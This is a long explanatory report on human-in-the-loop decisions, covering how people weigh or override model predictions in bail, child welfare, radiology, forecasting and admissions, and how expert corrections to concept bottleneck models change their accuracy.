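High agreement could also mean that the tool is usually right, so a cleaner test gives people the same advice under different labels. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favorite subject and family socioeconomic status, and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose recommendations that never differed by more than two percentiles between the two sources, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

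Participants who could change a recommendation were equally likely to do so whether it came from a person or a model. When they did change it, they stayed closer to the model's recommendations by a small but measurable amount. The typical change was around 10.5 percentiles, and changes to a model's recommendation were about 0.9 percentiles smaller than changes to a person's.

A larger problem was that participants changed the worst recommendations less often and by less, though a supervisor meant to prevent serious errors would need to do the opposite. Sele and Chugunova let 184 participants adjust the recommendation and made the other 108 submit it unchanged. The first group changed 63% of the recommendations, and their predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the second group. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles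 and 64% of the rest. They also moved the bad recommendations less, by 9.6 percentiles instead of 11.3.

The experiment is good evidence only that people can't pick out a model's worst errors when they have no information beyond the model's inputs. Participants had the same nine facts about each student that the model used, and they never learned how any student had done. The model was probably furthest off for students who did surprisingly well or badly, and the profile doesn't show which students those are. The child-welfare workers in the earlier study had information besides the score, and they did notice when it was badly wrong.

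Letting people adjust the model's answers also made them more likely to choose it. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and the option to adjust raised that share by seven percentage points. If staff would otherwise ignore a good model, getting them to use it may be worth losing 0.6 percentiles of accuracy.

### Radiologists with a better reader beside them

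*Under-reliance* is the opposite mistake, giving a model's answer too little weight, and it raises the spoil rate. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured it among 227 professional radiologists who were paid to read chest X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues first published the finding in 2023, and the field has moved on since then. The model they used came from a 2019 paper and was trained on about 250,000 X-rays.

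Each radiologist worked under four conditions in random order: the X-ray alone, with the model's probabilities for various diseases, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Medical records rarely settle whether a patient had a given chest condition, so the researchers measured the accuracy of each reading by its agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

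In one experiment, a model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities didn't improve their readings on average, even though they moved their own probabilities toward the model's. Readings improved when the model's predictions were very confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The radiologist's own confidence had the opposite effect, with readings improving when she was unsure and getting worse when she was confident. Seeing the clinical history did improve readings, so the radiologists had useful information that the model lacked.

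Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing gain to two errors. The first is under-reliance on the model, which they call automation neglect. Alone, it would only have made the model less helpful, because a radiologist who gives good advice half the weight it deserves still moves in the right direction. The harm came from the second error, which was treating the model's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own, although both were based largely on the same image.

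Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having the disease before anyone looks at the film, and a shadow on it leads both the radiologist and the model to estimate 80%. Two independent estimates of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, would combine to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow, the second adds no information and the probability is still 80%. If the shadow turns out to be harmless, both are wrong, and the model's agreement has made the radiologist more confident in the error. The fix rate also stays low when people and models make mistakes on the same cases, as in the image experiment, because people then lack an independent opinion where they most need one.

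Given these two errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients should go to either a radiologist alone or the model alone, depending on the model's prediction. Few should go to a radiologist who can see the model's output, though many more would if radiologists correctly combined that output with their own judgment.

Newer radiology studies seem more favorable, but they are only indirect evidence because they compare readers with and without a model and don't measure how readers weigh its advice. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, reports that the share of abnormalities readers caught on ordinary X-rays was 3.6 to 13 percentage points higher when they had a model. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, a study of collapsed lungs, found that junior readers improved the most.

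But people who use a model can do better than people alone without doing better than the model. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, reports that unaided readers caught 83% of fractures on CT scans, the model alone caught 89%, and readers with the model caught 88%. All three correctly cleared healthy patients at almost the same rate. Only three studies covered readers with the model, and the ranges around these figures overlap, but the pattern matches what Vaccaro and colleagues found across fields.

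There are also hints that people still rely too little on machine predictions. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, a senior radiologist marked 600 findings on a set of chest X-rays and the software marked 730. Two young radiologists marked 406 and 452 alone, and 449 and 502 with the software's help, still well short of the senior radiologist's total. Some of their caution was sensible, because the software reported 173 nodules and the senior radiologist only 92.

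The most encouraging result in the review of AI in radiology is from a randomized trial of breast-cancer screening. Screening with AI detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and reduced the workload by 44.3%. Such a large reduction probably means that people read fewer scans, or read them fewer times, so the trial seems to have tested a new division of work as well as advice to readers. If so, the result is consistent with what Agarwal and colleagues recommend, and it doesn't show that radiologists have learned to combine a model's opinion with their own.

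## What happens when officials and managers override models at work

Overrides at work have ranged from clearly harmful to probably helpful. In one American city, most bail judges would have seen fewer missed court dates and new arrests if they had followed an algorithm's ranking of defendants. In a Colorado county, fewer children went to hospital with injuries after social workers gained access to a risk score that they were free to ignore. The results seem to depend largely on whether people have relevant information that the model lacks. People also override a model because they care about something other than the outcome it predicts, and a study that measures only that outcome will count those overrides as mistakes.

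### How often people override

Judges reject harsh recommendations far more often than lenient ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommends release or detention. Judges there overrode the algorithm at rates similar to those Ben-Michael and colleagues report for Dane County hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation.

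| | Mid-Atlantic city, 62 judges | Dane County, one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations to detain or require cash bail that judges overrode | 54% | 48% |
| Share of recommendations to release that judges overrode | 12% | 11% |
| Share of all recommendations that judges overrode | 18% | 24.5% |

The overall rate is higher in Dane County because the assessment there recommended cash bail in 35% of these hearings, while the city's algorithm recommended detention in 16% of cases.

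Requiring approval doesn't necessarily stop people from overriding a model. The child-welfare tool in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* labels the highest-scoring reports as mandatory investigations, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers still dropped 34% of these reports. Override rates elsewhere range from about 3% for the Catalan prison tool to 75% for the sales forecasts that Fildes and Goodwin studied.

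### Bail judges against the algorithm

A judge can depart from an algorithm because she disagrees about which defendants are risky, or because she wants to release more or fewer people overall. To test only her judgment of risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The researchers compared misconduct rates, meaning the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested again before their case ends.

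Some of those low-scoring defendants stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from other judges' cases. Judges in the city work rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, it is largely chance who hears the case, and the judges' defendants are alike on average. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate that all defendants below that score would have if released. At each score cutoff, the researchers plotted all 62 judges' release rates against their misconduct rates, fitted a straight line and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%.

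By this estimate, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though that figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Even releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate, from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%, although more people would have committed misconduct because more would have been free.

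This is good evidence, though less direct than a randomized trial. Most of its strength comes from the chance assignment of judges, without which the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The straight line is an assumption, but at least 87% of judges still did worse when Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. The algorithm was a simple points system, and when judges were compared with a machine-learning model instead, 95% did worse.

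In Dane County, by contrast, the algorithm alone made more mistakes than the judge, possibly because of how a mistake was defined. Ben-Michael and colleagues count every unnecessary demand for cash bail as a mistake, so the assessment does badly if its threshold for recommending cash is too low, even if it ranks defendants well. In the hearings where the judge did not see the assessment, it recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, and she required it from 25%. The comparison at equal release rates removes the effect of the threshold. If the threshold explains the difference, the county could improve the recommendations by raising it, without changing the scores.

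The county's judge may also have been unusually good, like the best 10% of judges in the city. But there is no clear evidence that seeing the assessment made her better at choosing which cash-bail recommendations to reject. The trial data are interim, so the final results could differ.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The review finds no evidence so far that judges defer too much to the tools. In Virginia, where judges received risk scores for sentencing, the scores' influence declined over time. The good studies cover only a few tools, nearly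 all in the United States.

### Useful information and noise

*Private information* means facts about a case that a person has and the model lacks. It helps only if those facts predict the outcome and the person gives them roughly the right weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the model's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, and U for relevant facts outside the data, such as a gang tattoo. ε is *noise*, meaning influences on the judge that are of little or no use in predicting the outcome, such as fatigue.

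Suppose a judge must release 100 of 200 defendants. Half have a low score and a 10% risk of misconduct, and the other half have a high score and a 30% risk. If she releases the low-scoring half, 10 people commit misconduct. If she instead relies on a cue that turns out to be irrelevant, such as whether the defendant has a telephone number, and releases 50 people from each half, 20 people commit misconduct (5 from the low-scoring half and 15 from the high-scoring half).

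A second judge also releases 50 from each half, but she has read a note in the file that predicts behavior. The note divides the high-scoring defendants into 50 with a 4% risk and 50 with a 56% risk. She releases the 50 with the lower risk, and 7 of the people she releases commit misconduct, 5 from the low-scoring half and 2 from the high-scoring half. Each judge overrides the algorithm 100 times.

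In the mid-Atlantic city, too, Angelova and colleagues found that better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree didn't predict who would do well either. But judges with a background in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better ones, although with only 62 judges this is a rough estimate. The differences between judges weren't just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped predict her results in the second half.

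The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts that the algorithm uses, to find out what separated the two groups. Both groups' predicted decisions would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges' real decisions were better than the predicted ones, and the worse judges' were worse. This suggests that the groups used the recorded facts in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The evidence is indirect, because anything the model of the judges could not predict is counted as the effect of private information.

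A similar comparison in other bail data shows that inconsistency can make judges' decisions worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained to imitate judges did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. Such a model reproduces a judge's usual way of deciding without her lapses from it.

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges got their private information mostly on paper rather than in the courtroom. They generally decided before the hearing, from a report that contained the risk scores and some facts the algorithm ignored. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. The worse judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged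 with violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

The worse judges also reacted more to events unrelated to the case. Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did after police arrested a different defendant for a serious violent crime while he was on pretrial release, usually granted by another judge. Over the next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The worse judges detained more people, but misconduct among those they released did not detectably fall.

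In a survey, the better judges said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts to consider. That might help, but the better judges may not do better only because they predict better. They were also 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the difference between the two groups' results comes from what the better judges did after deciding to release defendants.

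### Social workers with the full file

Child-protection workers had much more information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the scores were wrong mainly because the live system returned zeros for parts of a family's history. Workers could look up the correct history, and they also knew what the caller had alleged. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

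Investigators then visited these families and decided whether to offer services. They offered them to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, and to 15% of the other investigated families in that score range. These decisions are better evidence than agreement with a corrected score, because the investigators had seen the families, but they still came from the same agency and don't measure harm to the child. Workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and new staff who start with a score on the screen might check the records less carefully.

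In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) measured harm more directly, using hospital records. They ran a randomized trial covering 4,681 children reported to child protection in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to choose which reports to investigate, and they choose about 30%. For randomly selected households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. Households that were reported again stayed in their original group. Workers didn't have to use the score, but according to their notes, they looked it up in at least 73% of cases.

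The score was based mainly on the family's history with the agency. It left out the new allegation, important information that the team always had. Managers also trained workers not to decide by the score alone. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score, even if the child has no history with the agency. A child with a long history may score high even when the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

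Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. It also lowered an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them, and several of the individual reductions were statistically significant only among children referred in the trial's first year. So the benefit is probable, but its size is uncertain.

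Workers achieved this by investigating more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, not by following the score. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and children with high scores were no more likely to get a visit than before. Workers also wrote more in their notes about family structure and changes in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together the family's past and let them concentrate on the new allegation. The notes fit this explanation, but the trial didn't test it directly, because it randomized access to the score and not how workers used it.

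The trial is strong evidence on the effect of giving workers the score, but weaker evidence that their discretion improved on it. The algorithm did not decide alone for any group of children, which would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated limits on how well it could have done, and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone. They also estimated the effect of relying slightly more on the score, and found that requiring investigations above a certain score would probably not have helped.

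### Planners and hiring managers

Sales forecasting allows the most direct comparison, because actual sales become known whether or not anyone adjusts the forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues found that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

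A likely reason is that planners make large changes when they know of something specific, such as a promotion, and small ones when the number just seems a bit off. The inference about past adjustments is strong, except that a company that stocks fewer goods because of a low forecast may also sell fewer, which makes the forecast look better than it was. A company can use its old records to test whether ignoring adjustments below a certain size would have reduced its errors.

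Hiring is harder to study because a firm never sees how the applicants it turned down would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) compared managers instead. As Angelova and colleagues summarize the result, managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. Unlike in the bail court, the override rate was therefore related to the quality of the decisions. But this comparison depends on the managers having had similar applicants to choose from, and because it measures managers' overall results, it can't show whether a particular override was wrong.

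Angelova and colleagues also point to mixed evidence on doctors who depart from written guidelines rather than from a model's output. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Yet Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do. Perhaps doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, but they may also be overconfident about their own care.

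### When there is no prediction to beat

In some jobs, the model flags a problem and a person decides what to do about it. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied college advisors at Georgia State University who received software alerts about students at risk. The advisors could, for example, suggest a different course schedule or send a student to career counseling. The study has no override rate because the software did not recommend a particular action.

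Schechtman and colleagues asked whether advisors chose whom to help using information that no algorithm had. Among students who looked alike in the recorded data, they found that five kinds of help were related to later grades or to staying enrolled. From this, they estimate that two in three of the advisors' actions were plausibly well targeted. In their notes, the advisors mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances, which supports this reading.

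However, the test can't prove that the advisors targeted their help well, because help and later grades would also be related if the help worked equally well for everyone and the advisors had handed it out at random. Schechtman and colleagues show that observational data alone can never prove good targeting by experts. The students were part of a randomized trial, and those with the special advising had higher grades and graduated at a higher rate. But the trial tested the whole program, including the alerts, specially trained advisors and regular reviews of each student's plan, so it did not isolate the effect of the advisors' discretion. Georgia State was also the only one of 11 institutions where the program had significant positive effects.

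In selective college admissions, it isn't clear what a correct decision would be, so Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, asked only whether a model's score changed the decision. They built two models from slightly different historical data. The models predicted admission about equally well, but more than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on which model was used. For each of 19,545 applications to a selective American university, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

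Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favorable score, even when the two models disagreed substantially. Because the researchers assigned the scores at random, this is strong evidence that the officers' decisions did not reflect arbitrary differences between the models. It doesn't show that the officers made better decisions than either model would have, because officers who gave the scores almost no weight would produce the same result and would also miss anything useful in them.

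### When people want something the model doesn't predict

An override can make a prediction less accurate and still be the better decision. In the Colorado trial, a score of 20 meant a 48% chance that the agency would remove the child, and a score of 15 meant a 14% chance. Suppose a team has time for one more visit and must choose between two families, one with each score. The agency already knows the higher-scoring family well, so another visit would lower that child's risk of serious harm by only one percentage point, while visiting the other family would lower their child's risk by five. The team should visit the lower-scoring family, although a study that compared its choices with later removals would probably count that choice as a mistake. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered where a visit would make a difference, as well as which child was most at risk.

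Researchers use the term *omitted payoff problem* for the error of judging a decision by one outcome when the person making it was weighing others too. The problem is especially serious in sentencing, where a judge also considers what punishment the crime deserves. In Virginia, judges tended to give young defendants shorter sentences than their risk scores suggested. Young people do reoffend more, so this leniency makes sentences a poorer match for the risk of reoffending, but a judge who thinks young people deserve less punishment has not made a prediction error.

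The additional goals that officials pursue when they override a model are not always good. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the Virginia judges also departed from the tool in ways that led to longer sentences for Black defendants. In the child-welfare office from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by contrast, workers' discretion made treatment more equal. Lee and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues' finding that the gap between the shares of Black and white children sent for investigation was 9% with workers deciding, but would have been 20% under the algorithm alone.

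If people who predict worse do better on something else, they may be pursuing a different goal rather than making mistakes. Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. They checked whether the judges who predicted worse were pursuing other aims anyway. The results were similar when they counted only violent crimes or weighted each offense by its cost to society. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. But the judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer, so the others had not simply given up accuracy for fairness.

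It also helps to ask people for a reason when they override. If someone says the risk is lower than the score indicates, the court or agency can check that claim against outcomes. Someone who accepts that the risk is real but overrides because the defendant is 18 is making a choice about priorities, and the court or agency has to decide whether it wants its staff making that choice.

People won't always give the real reason for an override, though, because some of their goals are self-interested. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail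 judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%, perhaps because the judge could point to it if something went wrong. If override rates change with elections or news stories while the cases stay the same, the overrides probably reflect pressure on the decision-maker more than information about the case.

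## How much true corrections to intermediate variables can gain

When people override a model, the result depends on how accurate their corrections are. Oracle interventions use only true corrections, so they show how much a concept bottleneck model's accuracy could rise. In the experiments below, correcting every concept raises accuracy by anywhere from one or two percentage points to about 30.

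### The intervention curve

An *intervention curve* plots a model's final accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. Researchers first run the model on a labeled test set and record its accuracy. They then replace one concept in every test case with its label, apply f again and record the new accuracy. They repeat this with two concepts, then three, and so on up to all of them. The count includes concepts the model already had right, so it measures how many concepts someone would have to check, which is usually far more than the number of mistakes.

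The left end of the curve shows the accuracy of the model alone. The right end shows the accuracy when f receives only true values, so the concept predictor g no longer matters. The difference between the two ends is large when g makes many mistakes that affect the answer and f is accurate given the true values.

The order in which concepts are corrected doesn't affect the score before any corrections or after all of them, but it can affect the scores in between. For the new models in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, scores rise steadily even when the order is random. *TRACE* (2026) is a model that judges from brain scans whether a tumor is responding to treatment. When the researchers corrected its concepts in a ranked order, its score rose steeply over about the first five corrections and then leveled off, but in random order it fell below its starting point after more than two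 corrections. The concepts include tumor measurements, percentage changes calculated from them, and flags for changes that pass a threshold. Correcting a measurement but not the percentage that depends on it gives the model contradictory values. A curve based on the best order is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a doctor corrects concepts in no particular order.

### Knees, birds and skin lesions

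Koh and colleagues drew the first of these curves. For the knee X-rays, they corrected the findings in the same order on every film. To choose the order, they corrected each finding on its own in a separate set of films and ranked the findings by how much this improved the predicted grade. The grade runs from 0 to 3, and they measured its error by the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Correcting two of the ten findings lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3, which cuts the average squared error roughly in half.

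Some of that gain may come from the zeros used in place of missing labels for patients who never reached the usual threshold for arthritis. "Correcting" one of those findings means entering a zero, which gives f information about the grade as well as the finding.

The three training schemes and a standard network, which goes straight from image to answer, made these errors before any correction:

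| Model | Knees, RMSE of the grade | Birds, share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee data, independent training did slightly worse than the other two schemes before correction but best once all ten findings were correct. This is expected, because it is the only scheme that trains f on true concept values. Corrections were less effective when f had a single linear layer instead of three layers, although the uncorrected models were about equally accurate. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

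On the birds, too, corrections worked best with independent training. Part of the reason may be the ad hoc scores that Koh and colleagues entered for "present" and "absent" in the other models. They tested this by training another joint model whose f received probabilities, so that a correction could be 0 or 1. Without corrections, this model got more birds wrong (22.4% instead of 19.9%), but corrections helped it more. A developer who picks the model with the best uncorrected accuracy may therefore pick one that gains less from an expert's corrections.

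A large gain in accuracy required corrections to several groups of bird attributes. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that a standard, sequentially trained model needed about 13 corrections per photograph to go from around 68% accuracy to 90%. Each correction covered all the attributes in one of 28 groups, such as every possible wing color. They also corrected the concepts the model was least certain about first, which worked much better than a random order.

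Checking 13 groups of attributes on each of 100 photographs takes 1,300 checks and yields 22 more correct answers, or about 59 checks for each. Correcting the remaining 15 groups raised accuracy only to 93.9% and took nearly 400 checks for each additional correct answer. Most checks find no error, because the sequential model that Koh and colleagues trained got about 3.4% of the 112 attributes wrong, or around four per photograph.

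The advantage of independent training over sequential training varies by dataset. Singhi and colleagues also compared the two schemes, using the area under the intervention curve to summarize accuracy across all numbers of corrections. The area was about 8% larger with independent training on the bird dataset, less than 1% larger on a dataset of animals, and practically the same on one of celebrity faces.

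All of these bird results rely on the species-level labels. Skirzyński and colleagues instead used the original labels for individual photographs, on 25 of the 200 species. Accuracy rose from 39.6% to only 42.5% after up to ten corrections per photograph, and to 70.6% with all 312 attributes corrected. That is 23 points below the 93.9% that Singhi and colleagues reached, even though there were fewer species to tell apart. The comparison is rough because the 70.6% comes from a single training run with a different model, but it suggests that the species-level labels account for a good part of the high figures.

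Their results were more encouraging with photographs of skin lesions, in which clinicians had labeled seven visible patterns. A model that used those patterns to recognize melanoma improved from 69.0% to 73.6% with up to two corrections per lesion and to 83.8% with up to five. Correcting all seven did not improve it further. The gain of 14.8 points is substantial, but a real dermatologist would not always agree with the labels.

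### Robots with a known rule

With real images, a disappointing result is hard to diagnose. The labels may be noisy, the concepts may leave something out, or the model may be at fault. Skirzyński and colleagues designed their fictional robots to separate these causes. They drew 7,680 different robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, and decided the type from a score that they wrote themselves:

score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

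Each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if it doesn't. A robot with a positive score is almost certainly a Glorp, and one with a negative score is almost certainly a Drent. The score is less reliable for the 8% of robots that are only half a point from zero, where it indicates the wrong type 11% of the time. Someone who knew the rule and saw every feature would classify 99% of robots correctly.

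The researchers then added difficulties that a real project might face. The images are only 32 pixels square, and the model detects knees no better than chance. Elbows affect the type but are not on the list of concepts. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The training images show only six of these shapes, but the test images show all ten equally often.

One model had seven concepts taken from the rule, including "pointy feet". Another had the twelve concepts that annotators would list after looking at the training images. They would see six kinds of feet and might well list each separately, without noticing that what matters is whether the feet are pointy.

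The corrections were always true, but only some robots were eligible for them. A robot was eligible only if, according to the model's own probabilities, correcting it had more than a 20% chance of changing the answer. The "all concepts" column therefore covers all concepts of the eligible robots.

| Concepts | No correction | Up to one concept | Up to three concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
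| From the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Listed by annotators | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |

The unrestricted network, for comparison, was right 88% of the time. With the rule's concepts, a single correction per robot was enough to overtake it. With the annotators' concepts, the model stayed behind at every level of correction. (Gains were smaller with simulated experts who made mistakes, and correction usually reduced the accuracy of models trained on automatically labeled concepts.)

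### What sets the size of the gain

Because we know the rule, we can work out that most of the improvement from 84.5% to 92.0% comes from the knees, which the model gets wrong half the time.

Misreading a robot's knees changes the model's answer only when the robot's other features leave the decision close. Take a robot with flat feet, no elbows and three of the five features worth six points. Without knees it scores 18 − 16.5 = 1.5 and is a Glorp. With knees it scores −1.5 and is a Drent. If the robot had four of those features, it would score 7.5 without knees or 4.5 with them, and would be a Glorp either way. Across all combinations of features, knees can decide the model's answer for about 31% of robots. Since the model misreads knees half the time, correcting them changes its answer for about 16% of robots.

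Not all of those changes are improvements. Suppose a robot like the first one has elbows but no knees. Its score is −0.5, so it is probably a Drent. If the model wrongly detects knees, it answers Drent and is right by luck. Correcting the knees turns the answer into Glorp, because the model has no concept for the elbows that tip the balance the other way. By the same calculation, 77.6% of the changed answers go from wrong to right and 22.4% from right to wrong. In the override formula from the section on measurement, this gives

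0.156 × (0.776 − 0.224) = 0.086,

or a gain of 8.6 points. The measured gain was 7.5, probably a little lower because some robots didn't qualify for correction.

The gain from correcting a concept depends on how often the model gets it wrong, how often fixing it changes the answer, and how many of those changes are for the better. Correction therefore gains little when the model almost always gets the concept right, however important it is, or when the model often gets it wrong but hardly uses it.

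Skirzyński and colleagues also tried a second rule, in which a robot is a Drent only if it has knees, flat feet and an open mouth. The model can't detect two of these three concepts, and the rule doesn't use elbows. The model with the rule's concepts started at 83.9% accuracy, worse than the 87.5% it would get by calling every robot a Glorp. One correction per robot raised accuracy to 95.2%, and correcting everything raised it to 97.3%. The total gain was nearly twice as large as under the first rule, and the final accuracy was higher because the list of concepts was complete.

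### When the list leaves something out

An *incomplete concept set* is one whose true values do not fully determine the answer. This limits how much corrections can improve predictions, however many values an expert checks. The annotators' list of six foot concepts is an example. In the test images, 40% of robots have one of the four foot shapes that never appeared in training. All six concepts are correctly marked "false" for these robots, so an expert has nothing to correct. But those values don't determine whether the feet are pointy, which counts for more in the rule than any other feature.

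After full correction, the model was right for 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the rest. The model with the single concept "pointy feet" was right for 91% and 93%, respectively. The unfamiliar feet account for nearly all of the difference between the two models. To remove this limit on accuracy, the developers would have to change the list of concepts and retrain, since asking experts to check more of the existing concepts would not help.

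Even the concepts from the rule leave out elbows. The rule implies that nobody could exceed about 93% without knowing about the elbows, so the model's 92.0% is close to the best possible with those concepts.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs meant to remedy this by letting some information from the image reach the answer without going through the named concepts. None of them beat the unrestricted network after perfect corrections to the annotators' concepts. In one, a *concept embedding model*, each concept is a list of numbers instead of a single value. A separate classifier trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet could identify the shape of the feet from these numbers with 99% accuracy. But the part of the model that predicts the type was trained without any such robots, and it made little use of the information.

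Real datasets differ just as widely in how much their concepts determine the class. Singhi and colleagues found that enough corrections made the model's answers essentially perfect on the animal photographs, which have 85 attributes for 50 kinds of animal. On the celebrity faces, which have eight concepts for 256 classes, accuracy stayed below 38% even after they corrected every concept. They take this as a strong sign that the concepts contain too little information, and also describe the labels as noisy.

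A developer can check for this kind of ceiling before recruiting experts by feeding the true concept values of a labeled test set to f and measuring its accuracy. If f is no more accurate than an unrestricted network, even perfect corrections won't make the bottleneck model worth having for its accuracy. The test set has to include the unusual cases. A developer who tested the annotators' model only on robots with familiar feet would have measured 92% accuracy and missed the problem.

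### A constraint that improves the model and removes the gain

Developers sometimes restrict f so that it agrees with expert knowledge. In a melanoma model, they might require that streaks never lower the estimated risk. Skirzyński and colleagues tried a false restriction, that having knees never counts against a robot being a Glorp. A developer could easily believe this, because robots of both types can have knees and the model can't detect knees anyway. In the true rule, knees do count against it, and the closest weight to the true one that training could choose was zero.

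The change would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. On the training data, where f receives true concept values, accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. On test images without any correction, the restricted model was more accurate than the original because its answer no longer depended on a random guess about the knees. But correcting every concept raised the restricted model's accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original, which was then the more accurate of the two.

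The comparison also shows that a large gain from correction doesn't necessarily mean a model is good. Knowing about the knees adds only about 1.5 points (93.0% versus 91.5%). Most of the original model's gain came from fixing errors caused by its reliance on a detector that didn't work. The restricted model is the better choice if nobody will check the knees, and the original is better if an expert will check them reliably. A developer choosing between two such models should compare their accuracy at the number of corrections people will actually make.

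## Choosing which cases and which variables a person should check

Nobody has time to check every concept in every case, so developers have to decide what people should check. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) halved a bird classifier's error by correcting 12 attributes per photograph when they started with the model's least certain predictions, but needed 43 when they picked attributes at random. Before choosing concepts, developers have to decide which cases a person should see at all.

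### Which cases to send to a person

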